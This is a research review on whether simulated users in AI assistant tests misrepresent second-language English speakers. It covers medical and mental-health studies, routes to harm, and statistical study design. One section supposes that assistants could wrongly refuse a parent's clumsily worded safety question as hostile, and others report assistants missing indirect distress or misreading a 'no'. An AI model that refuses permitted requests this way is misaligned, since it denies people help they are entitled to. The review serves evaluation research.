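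The wording of a question can affect how much the user learns, even when the answer is accurate. For *MIRA*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 low-risk medical questions in many versions, in English and Chinese, and gave them to five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some versions used correct medical terms and a clear structure, while others asked for the same information in simpler, less organised language. The models answered every question, and medically trained reviewers found no factual errors in a sample of 230 answers. But answers to the more simply worded questions included less of the important content and fewer concrete next steps.

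On a 1-to-5 scale for missing substance, simpler wording made answers worse by only about 0.12 points, while the best and worst models differed by about 0.79. Colloquial phrasing made no clear difference to this score, and questions in Chinese received somewhat fuller answers than those in English. None of the questions imitated learners, so the study is only indirect evidence that people who lack medical vocabulary in English get less substantive advice.

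In *CompAIssionate Other*, Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used a design closer to that of the biographies. They added a sentence such as "I'm an immigrant" to the beginning of real posts about distress or suicidal thoughts, then compared six models' replies. This made little overall difference to refusals, recognition of suicide risk or referrals to crisis services. However, replies from several models more often attributed the distress to hardships associated with a marginalised identity, a connection the writer had not made. For example, an immigrant upset about an exam might get a kind reply about the loneliness of living abroad.

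### Real and simulated patients

The most direct evidence that simulated users can hide a safety problem comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine themselves in medical scenarios. Participants chose one of five responses, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

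The researchers then repeated the task with GPT-4o playing the patients, and also gave the scenarios directly to the three models.

| Who did the task | Chose the right response | Named a relevant condition |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 56.3% | 94.9% |
| Simulated patients using a model | 57.3% | 60.7% |
| People using a model | under 44.2% | under 34.5% |

People who used a model chose the right response no more often than the control group did, and they were worse at naming conditions. A developer who had tested only with simulated patients would have expected much better results.

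The simulation also failed to identify which scenarios were hardest for people. Where simulated patients were 10 points more accurate at choosing a response, people were only about 2 to 3 points more accurate. For naming conditions, simulated and human accuracy were unrelated. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, simulated patients chose the right response in all ten attempts or in none. A developer therefore couldn't use the simulated scores to decide which illnesses needed more testing.

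The transcripts help explain the gap. In 16 of 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues examined, the person's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in 7 of those the person added more symptoms later. In one scenario, a bleed around the brain, two people told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One also said that the pain had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o sent that person to emergency care. It told the other to lie down in a dark room. A patient who didn't know the word "suddenly" could have received the same dangerous advice.

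All the participants spoke English, the study wasn't designed to compare learners with fluent speakers, and the models are old. But learners face the same task with a smaller English vocabulary, so there is little reason to expect simulated patients to represent them better than they represented these participants.

A simulator can follow its instructions and still miss this problem. *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (2026) reports that when simulated patients had limited health literacy, 98.4% of the medical details they mentioned were accurate. This accuracy keeps a test focused on the intended illness, but it doesn't measure what a real patient would leave out or describe wrongly. Privacy makes real conversations hard to obtain, so *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) compares its virtual patients with human actors. Actors trained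 to present a case may also explain it more clearly than a worried patient would.

### The same symptoms in different words

Medical advice can change even when a message keeps all its clinical facts. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered patients' messages and asked four models, including GPT-4, whether the patient should manage at home, see a doctor or receive further tests. They used typing mistakes and extra spaces to represent patients with limited English or little experience of computers. The table shows the results for the question about managing at home, as percentage-point increases over the unaltered messages.

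| Change to the message | Advice changed | Advice changed towards less care |
|---|---|---|
| Typing mistakes | 7.0 | 1.0 (not significant) |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| Uncertain language ("maybe", "sort of") | 9.8 | 3.0 |
| Colourful language ("wow", "really") | 12.9 | 6.5 |
| Patient's gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 |

These figures are worrying, but they don't show that the models do particularly badly with second-language speakers. Swapping the patient's gender affected the advice about as much as typing mistakes did, which suggests the models were sensitive to almost any change. Adding extra spaces is also a poor way to simulate someone who doesn't know the word for a symptom.

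A related study, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues' *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), compared models with 36 medical students. The models changed their decisions more than the students did when messages became uncertain or colourful. However, the models were less likely to recommend managing at home to begin with, by about 37 percentage points on average. This caution offers some protection when messages are badly worded, but it also leads to unnecessary appointments. A developer testing with a simulator that always writes clearly would see only the advice given to clear writers.

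### Four possible routes to harm

The messages in this table are invented. They show how a learner's phrasing could lead to harm that a fluent, cooperative simulator would avoid.

| Route to harm | What a learner might type | What a simulator might type | Evidence that learners are harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant reads a request as hostile | "How much paracetamol kill small child?" | "What dose would be dangerous for a toddler? I want to be careful." | Weak, especially for bluntness alone |
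| The assistant misses a hint | "My head is very bad, also the neck" | "I have a sudden, severe headache and a stiff neck." | Indirect, but fairly strong on the assistant's side |
| The assistant misreads a yes or no | "No" (to "You don't need the backup any more?") | "No, please keep the backup." | None found |
| The user misses a warning | "OK thank you" | "So I mustn't drink any alcohol this week?" | Indirect, from English speakers |

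#### A request that sounds hostile

Learners often use "I want" statements, and they seem to use fewer supporting moves with a machine than with a person. Most other users are blunt with AI too. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) classified 250,000 conversations and found that users were blunt in 81.5% of them, giving terse commands or bare requests, and rude in only 0.9%. If an assistant mistook bluntness for aggression and refused such requests, it would fail most of its users, and the company would notice quickly.

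Research on tone mostly measures accuracy, not refusals. In *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025), most differences between rude, neutral and polite prompts were small enough to be due to chance. Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *No Universal Courtesy*, found that the effect of politeness varied with the model and the language, and that Llama was more sensitive than GPT. Given this evidence, bluntness alone is unlikely to cause harm, at least with current assistants.

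A poorly chosen word is a more plausible cause. The parent in the table wants to know what to avoid but writes "kill" where a fluent speaker would write "be dangerous for". The assistant might refuse, or treat the parent as a threat to the child, and withhold information the parent needs quickly. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) shows that phrasing can affect whether a model refuses without good reason, but it tested older models on tasks such as judging whether a text was offensive.

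Some companies also put a separate filter in front of the assistant. *RECAST* (2020) suggested that software for detecting toxic language might wrongly flag non-native writers, but did not measure how often this happened. A simulator would probably ask politely, state its harmless purpose and rephrase after a refusal, so the developer might never see the problem. It is still a conjecture that current assistants refuse such questions from learners.

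#### Distress and symptoms disclosed by hint

People hint at distress because they are ashamed, afraid of the reaction or unsure what is wrong. A second-language speaker may also hint without meaning to. Someone who doesn't know the word "hopeless" might write "my heart is tired", translating an expression that is clear in their first language. An English reader could take it to mean a heart condition or ordinary tiredness.

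*Finetuning Large Language Models for Automated Depression Screening in Nigerian Pidgin English* (2026) states that general-purpose models often miss the idioms and proverbs Nigerians use to express distress. The paper gives this as a reason to build a specialised tool but doesn't measure it, and Nigerian Pidgin isn't learner English. No study seems to have measured how well assistants recognise distress in messages from second-language speakers.

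The evidence on indirect distress in general is better. *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?* (2025) found that models could handle explicit statements of suicidal thoughts but struggled with implied ones. *Between Help and Harm* (2025) found that models often gave neutral, factual answers to indirect questions that might have come from someone in crisis, even though they could label the same questions as signs of crisis when asked to classify them.

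*DistressBench* (2026), a newer benchmark, shows the same gap between recognising a crisis and acting on it. It tested 25 leading models on 718 English conversations written by clinicians and crisis counsellors. When a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it still left out at least one required step, such as naming a particular crisis service, 35.3% of the time.

*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) gives a possible reason why hints cause problems. In its simulations, models improved the situation in 68.0% of depression scenarios but only 34.8% of psychosis scenarios. The depression scenarios named symptoms more openly, while the psychosis scenarios described behaviour that the model had to interpret. The two conditions differ in many other ways, so this comparison alone can't show that indirect wording caused the gap.

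Testers can script simulated users to hint at an emergency. In *SIM-UT* (2026), which tested medical chatbots for India, South Africa and Kenya, some simulated Kenyan users mentioned emergency symptoms while asking routine questions about diet and exercise. But a simulator without such a script is still given an illness, which it can describe in fluent English. If the assistant asks a vague question such as "Are you feeling safe?", the simulator can explain what is wrong, whereas a learner may think the question is about burglars and say yes.

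There is good evidence that assistants can miss distress that users express indirectly. It is unknown whether second-language speakers hint at distress more than other users do, or whether assistants miss their hints more often.

#### A "yes" that isn't consent

The customer-service tests treat an explicit "yes" as permission to act, but the word doesn't always mean agreement. In Japanese, *hai* can mean only that the listener is following. Customers may also say yes because a refusal feels rude. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports that refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tend to avoid a direct "no" out of politeness. It examined refusals by models, not customers, so it is only weak evidence about what learners do. Learners may also refuse a machine more directly if they feel no need to be polite to it.

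Negative questions can cause the same problem even when politeness isn't involved. Suppose an assistant asks, "You don't need the backup any more?" In English, "no" normally means that the user doesn't need it. In Japanese, Korean or Mandarin, "no" can mean "that's wrong, I do need it". If a learner carries this pattern into English, the assistant could delete the files she was trying to save.

If the task required the backup to survive, a database check would catch the error, but only when the test included someone who answered this way. A simulator following English conventions would add "please keep it" or use "no" as the assistant expects. This way of answering is well known, but there seem to be no figures on how often it misleads an assistant. Even a rare mistake could matter, because although a cancelled booking might be restored, it may be impossible to undo the deletion of photographs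 or the disclosure of a medical record.

#### A warning the user doesn't understand

English speakers often soften instructions, including important ones. "You may want to avoid alcohol while taking this" is usually a warning, but a learner who reads it literally could take it as a suggestion. Others may not know "avoid" or may miss an "unless" halfway through a long sentence. Any of these readers might reply "OK thank you", which gives the assistant no reason to explain further.

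The medical study shows that useful information can get lost even among English speakers. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% to 73.2% of conversations, about twice as often as participants included one in their final answers. The models suggested about 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which only 34.0% were correct. The conditions participants listed at the end were correct only slightly more often, at 38.7%. Many people therefore seem unable to tell which suggestions matter. Learners would presumably find this at least as hard, since they also have to work out what the words mean.

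Simulated patients named a relevant condition much more often than people did. This may be partly because a simulator understands every word of the reply, but GPT-4o could also have used its own medical knowledge to choose among the suggestions, despite being instructed to have none. A test that checks only whether the assistant gave a warning would also miss the failure, because the warning is in the transcript.

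Shortening every answer wouldn't fully solve the problem. In Xu and colleagues' study, answers to simpler questions sometimes left out details a patient needs, such as when to seek professional care. Telling the models to adapt their language but keep the medical content the same improved Claude Sonnet 4.6's score for missing substance by about 8%, but made DeepSeek V4 Pro's slightly worse. The researchers didn't test whether patients understood either version.

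### Failures a simulator could invent

Simulated learners can also make an assistant look more dangerous than it is. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their generated biographies were caricatures and may have exaggerated the results. When they instead adapted biographies from real PhD students' web pages, GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed essentially no difference by country. Compared with no biography, Claude did worse on misconceptions for the Iranian students but better for the Chinese students. All these students were highly educated, so realistic writing may not be the only reason the differences were smaller.

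A simulated customer who keeps mentioning being foreign could draw the same patronising answers that Alexei got. Simulated distress can be a caricature too. *VERA-MH* (2026), a safety test for mental-health chatbots that uses simulated users, warns that such users may reinforce harmful stereotypes. It adds that therapy transcripts are a poor standard for realism because people are usually much more direct with a chatbot. A simulated learner who expresses despair only through proverbs could make an assistant fail a test because of messages that few real users would send.

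A false alarm can lead to harmful changes. If a developer responds by adding a crisis message to every ambiguous reply and a second confirmation to every action, second-language speakers will have more English to read before they get help.

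## How to test a simulator against second-language speakers

A direct test would give second-language speakers, first-language speakers and simulated users the same tasks with the same assistant. Existing studies have done only parts of this. Cheng (2014) compared spoken requests by Chinese learners of English at high and low proficiency with those of American English speakers, but had only 20 people per group and no assistant. The τ-bench studies had an assistant and simulators but didn't measure anyone's English.

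### Who takes part

Native speakers of Japanese and German would be good groups to start with. Much of the research on Japanese learners finds them too direct in English, while some German learners made requests less directly than native English speakers, so a simulator that gives every foreign customer the same style would get at least one group wrong. A third group could be speakers of a language that assistants probably handle less well, such as Amharic, which would give them more reason to write in English.

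Researchers should recruit an A2 group and a B2 group for each first language, plus one group of native English speakers. That makes seven groups with three first languages, or five with two. They should test reading and writing separately.

Every learner group also needs several simulators. One should be the fluent simulator that most developers use now, and another should have a prompt describing the learner's first language and proficiency level. A third could learn from recorded conversations with other learners of the same kind, who must not take part in the test.

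The researchers can then pair each human conversation with a simulated one on the same task, as Kantharuban and Mueller did. They compared whether both conversations succeeded, who caused each failure and, when the assistant was at fault in both, whether it made the same kind of mistake. This would catch a simulator that matches the human success rate but fails for different reasons. The study would also need at least two assistants to test whether simulators rank them correctly.

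### Tasks that don't supply the words

The usual written instructions would spoil a study of how people word requests. In one task that Seshadri and colleagues used, participants read that they wanted to "exchange the mechanical keyboard" for one with "clicky switches". They were also given their opening message. An A2 speaker who would not have thought of the word "exchange" could copy it from the instructions.

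Pictures reduce this problem. In *Crowd-sourcing NLG Data* (Novikova, Lemon and Rieser, 2016), people described restaurants from either a list of written attributes or icons on a map. Descriptions based on lists scored 0.82 for similarity in meaning to their source, and those based on pictures scored 0.62, where 1 means complete overlap. Novikova and colleagues attribute the difference to more varied wording. Other people also rated the picture-based descriptions as more natural and more informative. But the writers were native English speakers, and they were describing restaurants rather than asking for them.

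*Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) reports similar benefits in a later collection but notes that pictures are limited in what they can express. A drawing can show a tight jacket beside a larger one, but it can't easily convey that the customer should exchange the keyboard only if a full-size one is in stock, and otherwise keep it.

For such tasks, learners could read instructions in their first language. This may encourage them to translate word for word, which would exaggerate that language's influence. Giving a few tasks both as pictures and as written instructions, to different participants, would show how much the format matters. Written instructions don't work for native English speakers, because they would supply the English wording. Comparisons between native speakers' and learners' requests should therefore use only the picture tasks.

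The simulators should receive the same pictures or first-language text as the learners. Otherwise, the simulators start with English words that the learners had to find for themselves.

Even a well-designed task is invented, so participants may not make requests as they would in real life. *A Tale of four measures of pragmatic knowledge* compared learners' natural requests with their answers in role plays and two kinds of scenario questionnaire, and none of the three closely matched the natural requests. One remedy is to include a task with a real stake, such as asking the assistant to change the voucher the participant will receive as payment.

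The researchers could also ask each participant to write one of the requests to a human shop assistant. This would help show whether learners ask a machine differently than they ask a person. HU Berlin's *Language Situations*, a method for collecting comparable language from different groups, similarly has the same speakers communicate in formal and informal settings, in speech and in writing.

### What to record

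Two people who don't know whether a learner or a simulator wrote a message should code its core request, softeners and supporting moves separately. They should record "I want" as its own category, because researchers disagree about whether it is direct, and distinguish fragments from hints. When a message is ambiguous, the researchers can ask its writer afterwards, in the writer's first language, what it meant, which isn't possible in studies of old transcripts.

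The outcome measures should include the database check, the number of turns, and whether the customer gave up or settled for less. Participants can answer the τ-bench survey questions in their first language, along with an added question about what the assistant said would happen next. If a customer says she is getting her money back when the assistant promised store credit, she has not given informed consent.

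Serious harms are too rare for the study to rely on them occurring on their own. Even if no harm occurs in 390 conversations, the true rate could be as high as about 0.8%, or one in 130. The study should use invented accounts to create situations where harm is possible. At a fixed point in one task, the assistant could summarise the wrong item and ask the user to confirm it. In another it could ask "You don't need the backup any more?", and in a third it could give a softly worded medical warning. The researchers would record who objects, who agrees by mistake and who can explain the warning afterwards.

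Researchers should keep participants who misunderstand the assistant. Before each task, a short check in the participant's first language can establish that they understand the goal, so that later confusion is more likely to come from the conversation.

### How much error comes from chance

Even if the assistant's true success rate were the same with a simulator as with people at every level of difficulty, the measured calibration error would still be above zero, because each human success rate is estimated from a small sample.

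Forty people who do four tasks each produce 160 conversations, or about 27 at each of six levels. If the true success rate is 45%, the standard error at one level is

√(0.45 × 0.55 / 27) ≈ 0.096

or 9.6 percentage points. The average size of a chance error, ignoring its direction, is about 0.8 times the standard error, which gives 7.6 points. A perfect simulator would therefore appear to be wrong by 7 or 8 points on average, and any one study would usually put it between 3 and 12. The figure is somewhat lower if success rates are close to 0% or 100%.

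The published errors for young adults in the four-country study run from 13.0 to 18.9 points, all above the range expected from chance alone, so the simulator probably differs from people in every group. The differences between groups are much less certain. By the same arithmetic, chance could move the difference between two groups' errors by roughly 7 to 11 points in either direction, and the largest published difference among these groups is 5.9. The results therefore can't show that the simulator represents Kenyans better than Indians, or young speakers of Standard American English better than either.

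The evidence is stronger for Americans of all ages. The calibration error was 11.7 for speakers of Standard American English (roughly 480 conversations) and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English (roughly 410). The difference was 8.6 points, and chance would account for up to about 7 points between groups of that size.

The simulator's results contain noise as well, because Seshadri and colleagues based their difficulty levels on only five simulated runs per task. If the assistant has a 20% chance of succeeding on each run of a task, it has about a one-in-three chance of failing all five (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), which would put the task in the 0% level. Some of people's surprising success on the "impossible" tasks may therefore have come from tasks that the assistant could sometimes complete with simulated users too. Zhou, Sun and colleagues used a steadier measure of difficulty,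 the average success rate across all their simulators.

Researchers can also estimate the noise by comparing people with other people. In that study, separate batches of participants differed from one another by 8.1 points. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues likewise score real users against a separate sample of real users to set the standard a simulator should reach. *MIMESIS* (2026) reports an error of 6.9 points for its trained simulator on τ-bench, compared with 18.8 for GPT-5.5. That is a large improvement, but it doesn't mean the simulator matches people better than another group of people would, because with samples of this size, 6.9 and 8.1 are both close to what chance would produce.

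### How many conversations the study needs

Suppose the assistant succeeds 45% of the time with learners and 55% with first-language speakers. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.45 × 0.55 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.10² ≈ 390 conversations

Here 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The table gives approximate numbers for other questions the study might address. These are based on a success rate near 45%, one conversation per person, and enough simulated conversations to make the simulator's noise negligible.

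| Question | Human conversations per group |
|---|---|
| Do learners and first-language speakers differ by 10 points? | 390 |
| Does a simulator differ from one group by 10 points? | 195 |
| Is the simulator's error 10 points larger for learners than for first-language speakers? | 390 |
| Is the simulator within 10 points of one group, if it is in fact perfect? | 210 |
| Is it within 5 points, if it is in fact perfect? | 850 |

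Several conversations from the same person give less information than the same number from different people, because someone who struggles with one task is likely to struggle with the next. The required number of conversations grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of conversations per person and ρ is how strongly their outcomes correlate. With four conversations each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.3, so a group that would have needed 390 conversations needs about 507, from 127 people. Five groups would need 635 people, and seven would need 889.

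Seshadri and colleagues used a statistical model that accounts for repeated conversations. This prevents false confidence but can't make up for having too few people.

### Showing that a gap is small enough

Researchers can use equivalence testing to show that a simulator matches learners closely enough. A finding of no significant difference doesn't show this, because the study may have been too small to detect a real difference. In an equivalence test, researchers first decide how large a gap they could tolerate, then check whether the whole range of plausible gaps, usually a 90% confidence interval, lies within that limit. This corresponds to two one-sided tests at the 5% level.

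Suppose the limit is 10 points, and the assistant succeeds 52% of the time with the simulator and 48% with learners. With 160 human conversations, the interval for the gap runs from −2.5 to 10.5 points. It includes zero, so the difference isn't significant. But it also extends past 10, so the study hasn't shown that the simulator is good enough. With 640 conversations, the interval would run from 0.8 to 7.2, which is entirely above zero and below 10, so the difference would be significant but small enough to accept.

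The limit must depend on the purpose of the test. A company might accept a limit of 10 points when choosing between two designs for a returns page, but probably not when testing an assistant that gives advice on medicines. The company must also choose the limit before seeing the results, since almost any simulator passes if the limit is wide enough.

Even then, passing can mean little. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) point out in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* that a simulation that shows no effect will pass whenever the human effect is clearly smaller than the limit. They re-examined GPT-4's predictions for 70 survey experiments and found that 58 predictions passed, but a prediction of zero would also have passed in 42 of those cases.

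The same could happen with learners. If they succeed 4 points less often than first-language speakers, with an interval from 1 to 7, a simulator that treats the two groups identically is still within the 10-point limit. The ordinary fluent simulator is a useful comparison because, if it also passes, the simulated learner's pass is no evidence that it has captured anything about learners.

Shao and colleagues also calculate how many people must be tested for the human data to be precise enough for any simulator to pass. A limit of 0.2 standard deviations, which is about 10 percentage points at these success rates, requires about 136 people per group. Half that limit requires about 540. Running more simulations can't reduce the number of people needed.

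### What agreement between simulators can show

Running six simulators costs far less than recruiting six groups of people, but simulators can agree because they make the same mistake. In Zerhoudi's survey study of 60 opinion questions, errors common to all six models accounted for 58% of the error variance. Asking each model more times makes its estimate more precise but doesn't remove these shared errors.

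About 65% of the shared error was the same in every country, so it cancelled in comparisons between countries. The rest varied by country and accounted for 21% of the original variance.

An example with invented success rates shows what this means for learners:

| | Fluent speakers | Learners | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With real users | 62% | 45% | 17 points |
| Simulators overstate both by 8 points | 70% | 53% | 17 points |
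| Simulators overstate by 8 and 20 points | 70% | 65% | 5 points |

In the second row, both success rates are wrong, but the errors cancel, so the comparison is right. In the third row, the errors don't cancel, and the comparison hides most of a serious disadvantage. Every simulator could produce the third row, so perfect agreement between simulators wouldn't show that they are right.

The third row is quite likely for second-language speakers, because a simulator that understands every reply is a realistic enough fluent customer but not a realistic A2 customer. This is an inference, but simulators' errors have differed between groups in other research. In *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, simulated shoppers resembled real buyers more closely than real non-buyers, though the study covered only one language and one kind of sale. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites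 that work as evidence that simulators compress differences between groups. It also cites a study that found similar slopes for participants and their simulated twins, so simulators don't always compress these differences.

Human data from some groups may help correct a simulator's results for others. Zerhoudi used data from seven countries to estimate the models' error on each question, then subtracted that error from the models' answers for five other countries. The average error for those five fell from 19.4 points to 12.9. A developer could try something similar by measuring a simulator's error with Japanese and German learners, then applying the correction to Korean learners. This would remove only the error the groups share. Zerhoudi's data were survey answers, which involve no conversation, so it is unknown whether the method works for evaluating an assistant.

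### A cheaper design

Few developers could repeat a study with 635 people for every new version of an assistant. They could instead simulate all the groups and tasks, then test a selection of them with people. Simulation can also be expensive. Gul and colleagues estimate that 100 usable conversations cost $0.11 with their trained UserLM-2.0 but $205.20 with GPT-5.6-Sol, because few of the larger model's conversations passed their check for sounding human.

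Disagreement between simulators can help decide which results people should check first, but it can't show that the rest are reliable. When Zerhoudi removed the 20% of country comparisons on which the models disagreed most, the share of wrong results among the clear cases fell from 63.7% to 54.8%. Of all the remaining comparisons, 51% were too uncertain to judge at a limit of 10 points.

The human sample should also include a random selection of tasks on which all the simulators agree, because this is the only way to discover an error they share. It should include tasks where a mistaken "yes" could do lasting damage, regardless of the simulators' results.

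The two kinds of data can then be combined. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, distinguish this from testing a simulator once and then treating it as a substitute for people, which they consider useful for exploration but unable to guarantee unbiased results. In its simplest form, the combined estimate is

success with learners = simulated success on all tasks + average of (real − simulated success) on the tasks learners also did

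Suppose the success rate over all tasks is 65% with the simulator. On a random sample of 150 conversations, the rate is 63% with the simulator and 44% with A2 speakers. The simulator overestimates success by 19 points on this sample, so subtracting that bias from 65% gives a corrected estimate of 46% for all tasks.

The simulator adds more information the better it predicts which conversations succeed. If real and simulated outcomes correlate at 0.5, optimally weighting the simulated results makes 150 human conversations about as informative as 200 without the simulator. At a correlation of 0.2, the same 150 are only as informative as 156. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) makes the same point about survey experiments, that biased simulated responses can still make an estimate from a small human sample more precise, as long as they contain some information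 about the human result.

Hullman and colleagues stress that such methods depend on assumptions that researchers must justify. One is that the tasks people complete are representative of the full set. If the developer deliberately picks more of the difficult tasks, the calculation has to give each of those less weight. The people must also come from the group being studied, since data from B2 speakers can't correct an estimate for A2 speakers.

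A correction also applies only to the version of the assistant that people tested. If the next version writes longer explanations, A2 speakers may misunderstand more of them while simulated users still understand them all. The old correction of 19 points would then be too small, and the simulated results wouldn't reveal this. A developer would need to repeat at least part of the human check after any change to how the assistant writes.
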